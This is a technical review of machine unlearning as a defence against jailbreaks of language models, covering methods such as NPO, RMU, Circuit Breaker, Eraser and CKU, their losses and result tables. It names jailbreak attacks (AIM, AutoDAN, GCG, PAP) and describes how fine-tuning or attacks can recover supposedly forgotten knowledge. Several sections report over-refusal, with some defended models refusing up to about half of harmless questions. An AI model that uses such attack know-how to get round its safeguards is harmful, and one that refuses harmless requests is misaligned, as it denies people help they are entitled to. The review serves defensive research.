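# The limits of unlearning as a defence against harmful requests to language models

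## How knowledge removal works as a defence

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model's weights so that the model no longer produces or uses chosen knowledge. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang proposed it in 2015, and for most of its history researchers pursued it to protect privacy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but deleting a record from a database doesn't remove it from a model that has memorised it. Retraining the model without the record would remove it, but this usually costs too much for a large language model, so researchers look for cheaper edits that give nearly the same result.

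Safety researchers later adopted unlearning as a knowledge-removal defence, which relies on the model lacking the knowledge a harmful answer needs. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to remove whole areas of hazardous knowledge in biosecurity and cybersecurity, while earlier work had mostly removed individual records or facts. The new purpose makes the task harder. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) regard privacy as the most workable use of unlearning, because a deletion request concerns specific, identifiable data, whereas a dangerous capability can arise from combinations of harmless facts that the model keeps.

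### The case for removing the answer

Developers usually make a chat model safe by training it to refuse harmful requests. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which they pair harmful requests with refusals and adjust the model's weights until the refusals become likely. This works only if the model recognises that a request is harmful. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained model answer a request it would normally refuse, and its author needs only a wording that the model does not recognise as harmful.

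Prompts vary far more than answers do. Someone can ask about the uses of potassium nitrate through a school exercise, a line of dialogue for a play or another language, and a correct answer will still mention fertiliser and curing meat. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, argue that harmful requests follow the same pattern. They examined the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, which are the lists of numbers the model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Plain harmful questions formed a cluster. Adding jailbreak prompts moved the questions into new clusters, which would explain why refusal training on the plain versions did not carry over. The harmful answers stayed close together and apart from harmless ones. These clusters come from a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances, so they illustrate the argument more than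 they prove it.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue similarly in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that the internal state from which a model writes a harmful answer does not depend on the attack that elicited it, so a developer only has to cover the harmful outputs, without anticipating attacks. Li and colleagues had already described the result they hoped for: "even if they are jailbroken, unlearned models lack the hazardous knowledge" that a malicious user needs.

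Nobody can list every harmful answer, so the defence also needs forgetting to spread from the training examples to related material. Zhang, Yang and colleagues call this the ripple effect, and report that training on 100 samples cut the success rate of attacks on unseen questions from over 70% to under 10%.

### The training objective

Training uses two collections of text. The forget set holds the examples whose content the model should lose, and the retain set holds harmless examples that keep its other abilities intact. In Safe Unlearning, the method of Zhang, Yang and colleagues, each item of the forget set consists of a harmful question $x$, a harmful answer $y_h$ and a refusal $y_s$. The training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

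$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the balance. Eraser, another defence from 2024, also trains the model to forget the harmful answer and keep refusing, but it uses its own loss functions.

The oldest way to build $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ is gradient ascent. Ordinary training minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. Gradient ascent reverses the sign on the forget set $D_f$:

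$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\,\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the examples. Minimising this loss drives the probability of each answer toward zero, but the logarithm has no lower limit, so the loss can always fall further. Halving a probability of one in a billion lowers the loss by exactly as much as halving a probability of one half. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed for a simple classifier that an example the model has already unlearned keeps changing the weights at full strength. When they trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget biographies of fictitious authors, its general performance quickly fell to zero and its output turned into gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

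Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before unlearning, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\,\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The formula comes from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues dropped the better answer and kept the worse one. Their loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied, for each example, by a weight:

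$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two models agree, so $W$ is 1. With $\beta = 1$, once an answer's probability has dropped to a hundredth of its original value, $W$ is about 0.02 and the example barely changes the model's weights. A smaller $\beta$ delays this slowdown. With $\beta = 0.1$, $W$ is still about 0.77 at the same point, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent. For logistic regression, Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

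In experiments with 200 fictitious authors, negative preference optimization (NPO) combined with a retain term was the only method that met the criterion for meaningful forgetting of 10% of them while preserving most of the model's general ability. The experiments included no harmful requests or jailbreaks, so they are evidence that the training is stable, but they don't show whether NPO works as a safety measure.

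The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$ is usually ordinary training on the retain set, $-\mathbb{E}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Some methods instead penalise any change in the model's output probabilities from those of the original model. Safe Unlearning mixes 1,000 harmless dialogues with its 100 harmful questions, and without the retain loss the model's general performance drops sharply. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2, both forgetting and general ability improved, but a weight of 5 made forgetting worse again. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while the forgetting loss changes the facts inside them.

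Lowering an answer's probability does not determine what the model outputs instead. The refusal loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} = -\mathbb{E}\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)$, trains the model to output a refusal, and it is the same loss that supervised refusal training uses. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues left it out, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 responded to harmful requests with meaningless repetition. A model trained on the full objective has therefore been trained both to forget and to refuse. If it refuses a jailbroken request, the refusal alone does not show which kind of training was responsible.

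### Redirecting hidden states

Two other methods apply their losses to the model's hidden states and leave the output probabilities to follow. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) begins by drawing a random vector $u$ of length 1, which then stays fixed. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the hidden state at a chosen layer of the model in training, and $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ the state at the same layer of the frozen original. For harmful text $x_f$ and harmless text $x_r$, RMU minimises:

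$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\lVert h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\lVert h_\theta(x_r)-h_{\text{ref}}(x_r)\rVert^2$$

The first half pulls every hidden state on harmful text toward the same point, $c\,u$. That point is unrelated to the text, so the later layers receive little they can use to build an answer. The second half keeps the states on harmless text where they were. The scale $c$ needs careful tuning, because hidden states grow longer in deeper layers and training fails if the target is too short. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), describes a variant that matches the target to the length of the original state and so works at any layer.

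RMU may not remove any knowledge. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that much of its effect comes from noise that enters the model's computation when the model detects a harmful context, rather than from lost knowledge.

Circuit Breaker, the method of Zou and colleagues, has no random target. It asks only that the new hidden state on a harmful answer be orthogonal to the old one, that is, at right angles to it:

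$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CB}} = c_s\,\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{ref}}(y_h),\,h_\theta(y_h))\big) + c_r\,\lVert h_\theta(y)-h_{\text{ref}}(y)\rVert$$

The cosine is 1 when the two states have the same direction and 0 when they are orthogonal. The ReLU function turns negative values into zero, so training stops pushing the states apart once they are orthogonal. The variable $y$ is text from the retain set. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both. Zou and colleagues also tried RMU's loss in their set-up on Llama-3-8B, but it failed to converge.

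A model that already refuses well seldom enters the state in which it would write a harmful answer, so Zou and colleagues deleted the users' requests from the harmful training examples and kept only the answers. For Llama-3-8B, they also added refusals to the retain set to preserve the model's ordinary refusal behaviour.

Zou and colleagues trained Circuit Breaker through low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the frozen original ones. Ren and colleagues point out that such a method cannot erase what the original weights store. Circuit Breaker in this form can only redirect the knowledge, and Zou and colleagues describe their target as incoherent or refusal representations. Zhang, Yang and colleagues still class it with RMU as an unlearning method because both make harmful answers much less probable.

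### Attack success rate and perplexity

Studies of these defences mostly report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a response scored as harmful, or as not a refusal. The two scoring rules can disagree, since a string of nonsense is safe under the first but a successful attack under the second. Zhang, Yang and colleagues use the harmfulness rule and score responses with a classifier whose reported accuracy is about 94.5%. At that rate five or six labels in a hundred are wrong, so a gap of two or three points between defences on a hundred questions is little evidence that one is better.

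Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a given text. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$\text{PPL} = \left(p_1 \cdot p_2 \cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

Each $p_t$ is the probability the model assigns to the $t$-th token given the ones before it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues generated harmful answers with an uncensored model and measured their perplexity under Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For answers to the training questions, perplexity rose from 1.80 to 1.73 million after Safe Unlearning. The inverse of perplexity is the typical token probability, which fell from about 0.56 to about 0.0000006. After supervised refusal training, perplexity was 1.82. That model had learned to open with a refusal more often, but the harmful text was almost as probable as before.

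A rise this large proves that training has suppressed these particular texts, but not that the knowledge behind them is gone. Perplexity is an average, so it does not show which tokens became less probable. The same perplexity would result if half of the tokens kept their probability of 0.56 and the other half fell below one in a trillion. The fall also depends on context. In a harmful reply, the probability of the ordinary opening word "Here" went from 0.354 to about two in a hundred billion, while in a reply about business etiquette in Japan it stayed at 0.93. Training had suppressed the word in only one of these settings, and the same may be true of a fact. Perplexity on one wording also does not show how probable a paraphrase is under the model.

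Direct attempts to recover forgotten material have had mixed results. Ren and colleagues review several that succeeded. Models that had unlearned the fictitious authors by gradient ascent still produced correct answers to fragments of the original questions. Another team recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge with GCG, an automated jailbreak method. In further experiments, a little fine-tuning on harmless, related data restored supposedly lost knowledge. Barez and colleagues conclude that methods that rely on fine-tuning typically mask capabilities and leave the underlying patterns largely in place.

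Recovering knowledge after unlearning does not always prove that the model had only concealed it, though. Ren and colleagues also cite work on an attack so powerful that it can make a model output text it has never learned. Li and colleagues found little to recover in Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B after Contrastive Unlearn Tuning, a relative of RMU that steers hidden states toward those of a self-described novice. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer to a question from the hidden states, and the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. This rules out the easiest kind of recovery but not harder kinds, because a linear probe can detect only information that a weighted sum of the hidden states can extract.

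### Three outcomes behind a low attack success rate

An attack can fail because the model does not know the answer, refuses to give it, or produces incoherent output. When the scoring rule covers only harmful content, all three kinds of failure lower the attack success rate (ASR) equally.

Knowledge removal works as promised only if the model becomes ignorant, since no prompt can extract what is absent. An ignorant model would behave like one that had never seen the material. Llama-2-7B-chat appeared to do so after NPO with a retain term, writing fluent sentences about the forgotten authors but getting the facts wrong. However, a model can appear ignorant without being so. Ren and colleagues describe experiments on models unlearned by gradient ascent. The models' hidden states still clearly separated forgotten questions from all others, and placing a forgotten question next to an ordinary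 one spoiled the answer to the ordinary one. The researchers infer that the forgotten content has become a signal for the model to act as if it were ignorant. If so, the defence still depends on recognising harmful content, and less on recognising the prompt's wording.

A model that refuses harmful requests may still hold all of the relevant knowledge, and its attack success rate (ASR) can still be low. Zou and colleagues left Llama-3-8B-Instruct unchanged, trained a small classifier to detect harmful content in its hidden states, and replaced the output with a refusal whenever the classifier detected any. Average ASR over five test settings fell from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for Circuit Breaker. The classifier therefore achieved most of Circuit Breaker's reduction without removing any knowledge. The attacks in this comparison did not target the classifier, and an attacker who knew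 about it might succeed more often.

Many of the responses that Zhang, Yang and colleagues print are incoherent. Under jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.1-8B with Circuit Breaker tended to produce strings of repeated fragments, while with Safe Unlearning it produced a stock apology, sometimes several times over. Both kinds of response count as safe. Li and colleagues ran the GCG attack against Yi-34B on one biosecurity prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. The attack succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500, which they took as a sign of resilience. The gibberish shows that the attack failed, but it could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it can no longer write coherently about the subject.

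Multiple-choice tests alone cannot distinguish a model that lacks knowledge of a subject from one that has broken down on it. Both pick among four options roughly at random and score about 25%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) similarly argues that low accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, is insufficient evidence of selective forgetting.

The outcomes also differ for a person who asks a harmless question close to a forgotten subject. They can receive confident errors from a model that lacks the knowledge, a stock apology with no reason, or gibberish that does not even make clear that the model is withholding something. Zou and colleagues suggest a partial fix for Circuit Breaker: since its activation is visible in the hidden states, a system could detect it, stop the output and display a message that the request is considered harmful.

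## Eraser: forgetting the answer and keeping the refusal

Eraser is an early knowledge-removal defence with separate losses for forgetting and refusing. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) designed it for chat models that already refuse plain harmful requests but still answer some of them under a jailbreak. They tested it only on Llama-2-7B-chat, which had already gone through thorough safety training.

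The closest earlier method comes from Yao, Xu and Liu (2023). Their paper, *Large Language Model Unlearning*, proposed unlearning as a substitute for safety training that takes fewer resources. The method, which Lu and colleagues call GAM, applies gradient ascent to harmful answers, trains the model to respond to the same questions with unrelated harmless text, and keeps its output on ordinary questions close to that of the original model. Its training data contain no refusals. Yao and colleagues assumed that a developer with few resources has only examples of bad answers, so they accepted nonsense as the best available response to a harmful question. On Llama-2-7B, GAM cut the share of harmful responses to new harmful questions from 51.5% to 3%. The unlearned models produced mostly blank space or meaningless strings.

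Lu and colleagues start from a model that already refuses well, so they have good responses to preserve.

### The forgetting loss

The questions in Eraser's forget set come from AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful requests that a language model wrote. The answers are harder to get, because a safety-trained model refuses to write them. Jailbreaking the model to collect its answers takes a lot of work, so Lu and colleagues instead put the questions to Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, a public model that answers harmful requests. Llama-2 would have worded its answers differently, so the method assumes that answers to the same question are similar enough that a model trained to forget one will also forget the others. This is most plausible when a question has one standard answer.

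The forgetting loss is gradient ascent with one addition:

$$L_f = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\,\log \pi_\theta\big(y \mid T(x)\big)$$

The function $T$ surrounds the harmful question $x$ with random text that changes on every pass through the data. This imitates a jailbreak, where the harmful question usually sits inside a longer prompt. The aim is to make the answer improbable whatever text surrounds the question.

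### Potassium nitrate and the entity loss

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of everything in a harmful answer, including the names of ordinary materials. Lu and colleagues believe that the main ability a model loses this way is its understanding of the things the answer mentions, which they call entities. They trained Llama-2 with $L_f$ alone to forget how to make a bomb, then asked it what potassium nitrate can be used for. The original model had listed nine uses, including food preservation, fertiliser and photography. The unlearned model's reply mentioned "several medical and industrial applications" without naming any, and advised the user to follow instructions from a medical professional or the manufacturer.

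Facts about potassium nitrate are dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Barez and colleagues argue that such knowledge can't be selectively removed in a reliable way, because its meaning depends on context. The vague reply contains no errors, however, so it does not show whether the model had lost the facts or had learned not to state them. The warning against unsupervised use suggests the latter.

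To protect this kind of knowledge, Lu and colleagues built a retain set out of the harmful answers themselves. GPT-3.5-turbo extracted the entities from each answer. For each entity they picked one of ten question templates at random, such as what the thing can be used for, where to find it or what its history is. The original Llama-2 then answered the questions. Eraser trains the new model, $h$, to match the original, $f$, on these answers:

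$$L_h = \mathbb{E}_{D_h}\sum_t \text{KL}\big(h_t\,\|\,f_t\big)$$

$D_h$ is this retain set, and $h_t$ and $f_t$ are the two models' probabilities for the $t$-th token of an answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. The loss compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, so it preserves more than the one answer in the data. It also helps that Eraser's forget set and retain set both consist of questions and answers. Yao and colleagues found that when the two sets differ in format, a model can learn to choose its response by the format alone.

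### The refusal loss and the threshold

The refusal loss, $L_r$, has the same form as $L_h$, but it uses the harmful questions without the random text of $T$, paired with the original model's refusals. It therefore preserves the model's ordinary refusals but does not directly teach the model to refuse jailbreaks.

The full objective puts a limit on forgetting:

$$L = \max(0,\;\gamma + L_f) + L_h + L_r$$

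$L_f$ is always negative, and it falls as the harmful answers become less probable. Training lowers it until it reaches $-\gamma$. Below that, the first term is zero, and only the other two losses change the weights, which continues to repair the model. If the repairs push $L_f$ back above $-\gamma$, forgetting resumes. Lu and colleagues chose this design because forgetting is much easier than preserving abilities and would otherwise go too far. They set $\gamma$ to 2. With values from 3 to 5, the model's general ability no longer fully recovered.

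A threshold of 2 allows only mild forgetting. The formula for $L_f$ adds up the tokens of an answer, but the values Lu and colleagues plot are too small to be totals over a long text, so the threshold presumably applies to the average per token. Forgetting would then stop when the typical token probability falls to $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. This corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, compared with over a million after Safe Unlearning. At Eraser's threshold, a harmful answer is still quite probable text. Eraser may therefore protect the model mainly by making the answer less probable than the refusal Llama-2 already tends to give, rather than by erasing the answer.

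### Results on AdvBench and AdvExtent

Lu and colleagues tested Eraser against four jailbreak methods: AIM, AutoDAN, GCG and PAP. GPT-3.5-turbo scored each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and any score above 2 counted as a successful attack. They compared Eraser with GAM and with two defences that train the model to refuse. RSFT pairs successful jailbreak prompts with one fixed refusal, and CAT trains the model against artificial disturbances of its input. They measured general ability as average accuracy on seven standard multiple-choice tests.

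| Model | AIM, ASR (%) | AutoDAN, ASR (%) | GCG, ASR (%) | PAP, ASR (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 19.61 | 24.61 | 40.57 | 67.30 | 63.59 |
| Eraser | 0.57 | 2.88 | 8.26 | 8.84 | 63.76 |
| GAM | 30.00 | 32.30 | 15.00 | 15.00 | 62.27 |
| RSFT | 0.00 | 2.88 | 9.61 | 13.65 | 61.31 |
| CAT | 1.15 | 10.74 | 13.07 | 55.96 | 63.19 |

The attack success rates in the table are for AdvBench. Eraser did well under every attack, and its lead was clearest under PAP, which rewords the request. RSFT's training included successful prompts from the other three attacks, so its low rates there are expected. Eraser's average ability was slightly above the original model's, but it would have been slightly below without a rise in accuracy on one test, CB, from 53.57% to 55.35%.

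The comparison may be unfair to GAM because Lu and colleagues stopped its training early, at a limit of 2 like Eraser's. Yao and colleagues found that a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, still gave harmful responses long after the loss on harmful examples had risen sharply, so they advised training for three to five times as many steps as it took to reach that point. More training might have lowered GAM's attack success rate, though the model would probably also have produced more nonsense.

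AdvBench supplied both the training and test questions, so the table covers requests whose answers Eraser had trained on. To test other wordings, Lu and colleagues made a second set, AdvExtent. They reduced AdvBench to 139 distinct topics and combined each with three new sentence patterns, which gave 417 requests. Eraser's ASR on these ranged from 0.47% under AIM to 8.15% under PAP, while the original model's ranged from 17.74% to 76.97%.

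AdvExtent shows that the defence survives rewording, but it contains no topic outside the forget set. Its 139 topics may also overlap. *HarmBench* (2024) counts only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench, and *LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts only five types of crime and more than 20 questions about bombs, some of them nearly identical. *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (2025), the subject of the next section, uses the same two sets with Eraser as a baseline, so its results have the same limitation.

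Lu and colleagues attribute the attacks that still succeeded to harmful knowledge outside the forget set. They also acknowledge that Eraser protects only against the specific harms a developer lists, and that listing them all is hard. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) supports this concern with tests of a baseline that unlearns listed harmful examples. The attack success rate against this baseline fell to nearly 0% on the listed kinds of questions, but under jailbreaks it remained substantially higher than the rate against the paper's proposed method.

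### Forgetting random text

Lu and colleagues removed parts of Eraser one at a time and measured the effect under the AIM attack on AdvBench. They also replaced the harmful answers in the forget set with random token sequences, which contain no knowledge.

| Training | General ability (%) | AIM, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.59 | 19.61 |
| Full Eraser | 63.76 | 0.57 |
| Without random text around the question | 63.88 | 3.84 |
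| Without the entity loss | 63.43 | 0.00 |
| Without the refusal loss | 63.89 | 2.88 |
| Forgetting loss only | 62.24 | 0.00 |
| Forgetting loss only, on random tokens | 61.65 | 5.38 |
| Full Eraser, on random tokens | 63.61 | 19.03 |

The forgetting loss alone stopped every AIM attack but damaged the model. Adding the entity loss restored general ability, but 2.88% of attacks, about 15 of the 520, then succeeded. Adding the refusal loss as well reduced the number of successful attacks to three. These differences are small, and each appears to come from a single training run.

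The table only weakly supports the explanation that unlearning mainly harms knowledge of entities. Adding the refusal loss to the forgetting loss, without any entity questions, recovered 1.19 of the 1.35 points of lost ability. Refusals contain no information about potassium nitrate, so most of the measured decline must have been in something more general. Lu and colleagues suggest that the refusals helped to restore the model's general command of language. The seven tests cover broad reasoning and knowledge and were not built around the materials named in the harmful answers, so they cannot show whether the entity loss preserved Llama-2's knowledge of those materials.

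More surprisingly, a model trained only to forget sequences of random tokens had an ASR of 5.38%, down from 19.61%, a fall of nearly three quarters. The forget set contained nothing harmful, so the removal of harmful knowledge cannot explain the fall. General ability had also dropped by 1.94 points, and Lu and colleagues conjecture that a model which follows instructions less well also follows harmful instructions less well. If they are right, some of the apparent safety was lost competence. The drop in general ability may understate the damage, because a model can still pick the right option in a multiple-choice test after it has lost the ability to write a long, coherent answer.

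Lu and colleagues then ran the full Eraser objective on the random sequences. General ability returned to 63.61%, and ASR rose to 19.03%, almost the original level. They conclude that the protection had come from damage to the model and vanished when the other losses repaired that damage. With real harmful answers, the same objective gave an ASR of 0.57% at similar general ability, which they take as evidence that forgetting harmful content contributes to Eraser's defence.

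The threshold makes this second run harder to interpret. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so for tokens drawn uniformly at random, no model's expected average log-probability can exceed about −10.4. That is far below Eraser's threshold of −2. If Lu and colleagues kept the threshold in this run, the forgetting term was zero from the first step, and the model was trained only to imitate its original self. Such training would also leave both scores close to where they began. The run would then test Eraser without forgetting, and it would not show that restoring competence restores the risk.

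Using the forgetting loss alone avoids the problem because no threshold applies. On harmful answers, it produced an ASR of 0% and a general ability of 62.24%. Both results were worse on random tokens, so the content of the forget set does seem to matter. But the first random-token run is still a reason to be cautious about any defence that lowers both ASR and general ability. RSFT lost 2.28 points of general ability, more than the model trained on random tokens, and Lu and colleagues consider RSFT's low ASR unsurprising for that reason.

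The same confusion can arise when researchers test whether a model relearns forgotten material. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, studied models that users continue to fine-tune after release. They point out that a model that relearns little of the deleted knowledge may have become resistant to that knowledge in particular, or worse at learning anything. One variant of their method limited relearning about as well as the full method, but models trained with it learned new tasks less well than models without the added protection.

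### Refusals under attack and refusals of harmless questions

Lu and colleagues regard giving reasons for a refusal as part of a model's responsibility to its users. They illustrate how the defences differ with one request about insider trading, sent through the AIM jailbreak. The original model gave detailed guidance. Eraser refused, explained that insider trading is illegal and unethical, suggested looking for legal ways to invest, and offered further help. GAM produced garbled text, mostly capitalised words separated by codes for blank space, with a disturbing phrase unrelated to the request. RSFT gave a short standard refusal, and CAT answered only "I cannot do that."

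Each response reflects what the training rewarded. GAM had no refusals to learn from, and RSFT learned one fixed refusal for every prompt. Eraser's reasons and alternatives most likely come from the original Llama-2, whose refusals the loss $L_r$ preserves. A base model that refused curtly would probably still do so after Eraser. Lu and colleagues illustrate the quality of the explanations with this example but did not measure it across their test sets, so it is unclear how often Eraser's refusals are this helpful. The later section on safe-completion training covers what makes a refusal nuanced.

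The Eraser paper measures over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The test asks three questions about each of 50 topics from AdvBench: what the hazards are, how to dissuade someone from the act, and what legal risks it carries. The original model refused 8.00% of the 150 questions, and Eraser refused 8.66%, a difference of one question. CAT refused 29.33%, GAM 45.63% and RSFT 48.99%. When asked about the hazards of firearms, RSFT and CAT both refused, while Eraser listed seven hazards and the original model listed ten.

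This is a demanding test for Eraser, which had been trained to forget harmful answers on the same topics. Its low refusal rate is good evidence that a model can forget an answer without avoiding the whole subject. However, all three question patterns concern dangers, prevention or the law. A person can answer them without knowing how the materials in a harmful answer work, so the test provides little evidence about questions like the one on potassium nitrate. Measuring refusals would also not have revealed the original failure in that example, because the unlearned model replied without naming any uses.

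## Constrained Knowledge Unlearning and the limits its authors state

Constrained Knowledge Unlearning (CKU) uses nearly the same forgetting loss as Eraser but preserves the model's other abilities differently. Eraser trains the model on extra questions to repair the damage that forgetting does. Zesheng Shi and colleagues, who published CKU in *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* in 2025, consider this extra training complex and inefficient. They instead freeze the weights that matter most for ordinary tasks and use only the rest to unlearn harmful answers. They tested CKU on two safety-trained chat models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

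### Scoring, freezing and unlearning

CKU changes only the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each layer of a language model has one, which transforms each token's hidden state independently of the other tokens. Earlier research suggests that models store most of their knowledge in the MLPs. In a trial on Llama-2, Shi and colleagues also got the lowest attack success rate (ASR) and the best general ability when they unlearned in the MLPs alone.

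To locate useful knowledge, they run the model on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions with responses, and score every MLP weight:

$$I(W) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big|\,W \odot \nabla_W \mathcal{L}(x)\,\big|, \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y\mid x)$$

$W$ is a matrix of weights, and $D$ is the Alpaca data. The gradient $\nabla_W \mathcal{L}$ gives how fast the loss changes with each weight, and $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. Each entry of the product estimates how much the loss would change if that weight became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.005. The estimate considers each weight separately, so it can miss weights that matter only in combination.

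Shi and colleagues say they score neurons, but their formula scores individual weights. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines the same score, known as SNIP, explicitly for each weight.

Within each MLP, CKU ranks the weights by score and puts the top 80% in a protected set $U$. It then applies gradient ascent to harmful answers. The questions come from AdvBench and the answers from the same uncensored model that Eraser used. Before each update, CKU sets the gradient of every protected weight to zero, so only the other 20% can change:

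$$\nabla_{w_{ij}}\mathcal{L} = 0 \quad \text{for } w_{ij}\in U, \qquad L = \max(0,\;\lambda + \mathcal{L}_f)$$

As in Eraser, forgetting stops at a limit, once $\mathcal{L}_f$ falls to $-\lambda$, and Shi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1.5. If the limit again applies to the average per token, forgetting stops at a typical token probability of about 0.22, which is even milder than Eraser's 0.14. Values of $\lambda$ below 1 changed neither safety nor general ability, as one would expect if the average started near −1.

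Unlearning worked best in layers 8 to 12, which Shi and colleagues treated as a block of four. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so unlearning in four of them with 80% of the weights frozen would change only about 2.5% of the model's MLP weights.

The score uses no harmful text. CKU locates useful knowledge and assumes that changing other weights can remove harmful knowledge. That assumption is doubtful for dual-use knowledge. If a weight helps the model explain what potassium nitrate does in fertiliser, it will score high and stay frozen, even if it also supports a harmful answer. Shi and colleagues suggest that ASR doesn't reach zero because the retained knowledge includes harmful content.

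Freezing a weight does not guarantee that the model keeps the ability the weight supports, because the output also depends on the other weights. Wei and colleagues froze the weights most critical to refusals in Llama-2-chat models, but fine-tuning could still break the refusals unless it changed the model only slightly. Training may have created new pathways around the frozen weights.

### Scored and random selection

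If the score identifies useful knowledge, protecting the highest-scoring weights should work better than protecting random ones. Shi and colleagues made this comparison on Llama-2-7B-chat under the GCG attack:

| Protected weights | GCG, ASR (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 1.20 | 57.85 |
| Random | 2.16 | 57.42 |

The paper describes the loss of general ability under random selection as considerable, but the random version's average is only 0.43 points below the scored version's and 0.12 points below the undefended model's 57.54%. The scored version's average is above the undefended model's and also above the 57.51% that CKU gets in the paper's main results, so the two sets of results probably come from different settings.

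The safety difference is just as small. The percentages correspond to five successful attacks out of the 417 requests in AdvExtent with scored selection and nine with random selection. The undefended model had 17, and CKU had seven in the main results. Random selection therefore reduced successful attacks by two thirds as much as scored selection did. Shi and colleagues had also used GCG to choose the 80% rate and the layers, which may have favoured scored selection.

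A score of this kind is not enough to confirm where a model stores knowledge. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, point out that checking one attribution method against another shows only whether the two agree. They trained the personal details of invented people into chosen weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, so they knew which weights held the details. Leading unlearning methods suppressed the details in the output but targeted those weights very imprecisely, and attacks could bring the details back. When unlearning targeted the right weights, even a simple gradient method resisted these attacks. The experiment shows that a method can score well on outputs while locating knowledge poorly, but it concerned personal data, so it gives little evidence of how well CKU finds its targets.

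### Variation by dataset, attack, system prompt and model

Shi and colleagues state two limitations. CKU's "effectiveness varies across different domains or datasets", and although it rejects harmful instructions well, it "may occasionally struggle to provide nuanced explanations in highly complex or ambiguous contexts". They don't say what counts as a domain or an ambiguous context, and they don't claim that CKU misjudges which ambiguous requests to refuse.

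The main results vary widely for several reasons. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent, and an attack counts as successful if the response contains no standard refusal phrase.

| Attack | Requests | Llama-2, undefended | Llama-2, CKU | Llama-3, undefended | Llama-3, CKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | AdvBench | 3.27 | 0.19 | 3.08 | 0.00 |
| AIM | AdvExtent | 10.79 | 0.48 | 9.83 | 0.24 |
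| GCG | AdvBench | 11.54 | 4.23 | 9.04 | 2.69 |
| GCG | AdvExtent | 4.08 | 1.68 | 3.60 | 1.20 |
| AutoDAN | AdvBench | 20.77 | 6.54 | 18.65 | 5.96 |
| AutoDAN | AdvExtent | 27.10 | 12.71 | 24.46 | 9.83 |
| Decoding, with system prompt | MaliciousInstruct | 19.00 | 7.00 | 17.00 | 6.00 |
| Decoding, no system prompt | MaliciousInstruct | 92.00 | 71.00 | 91.00 | 69.00 |

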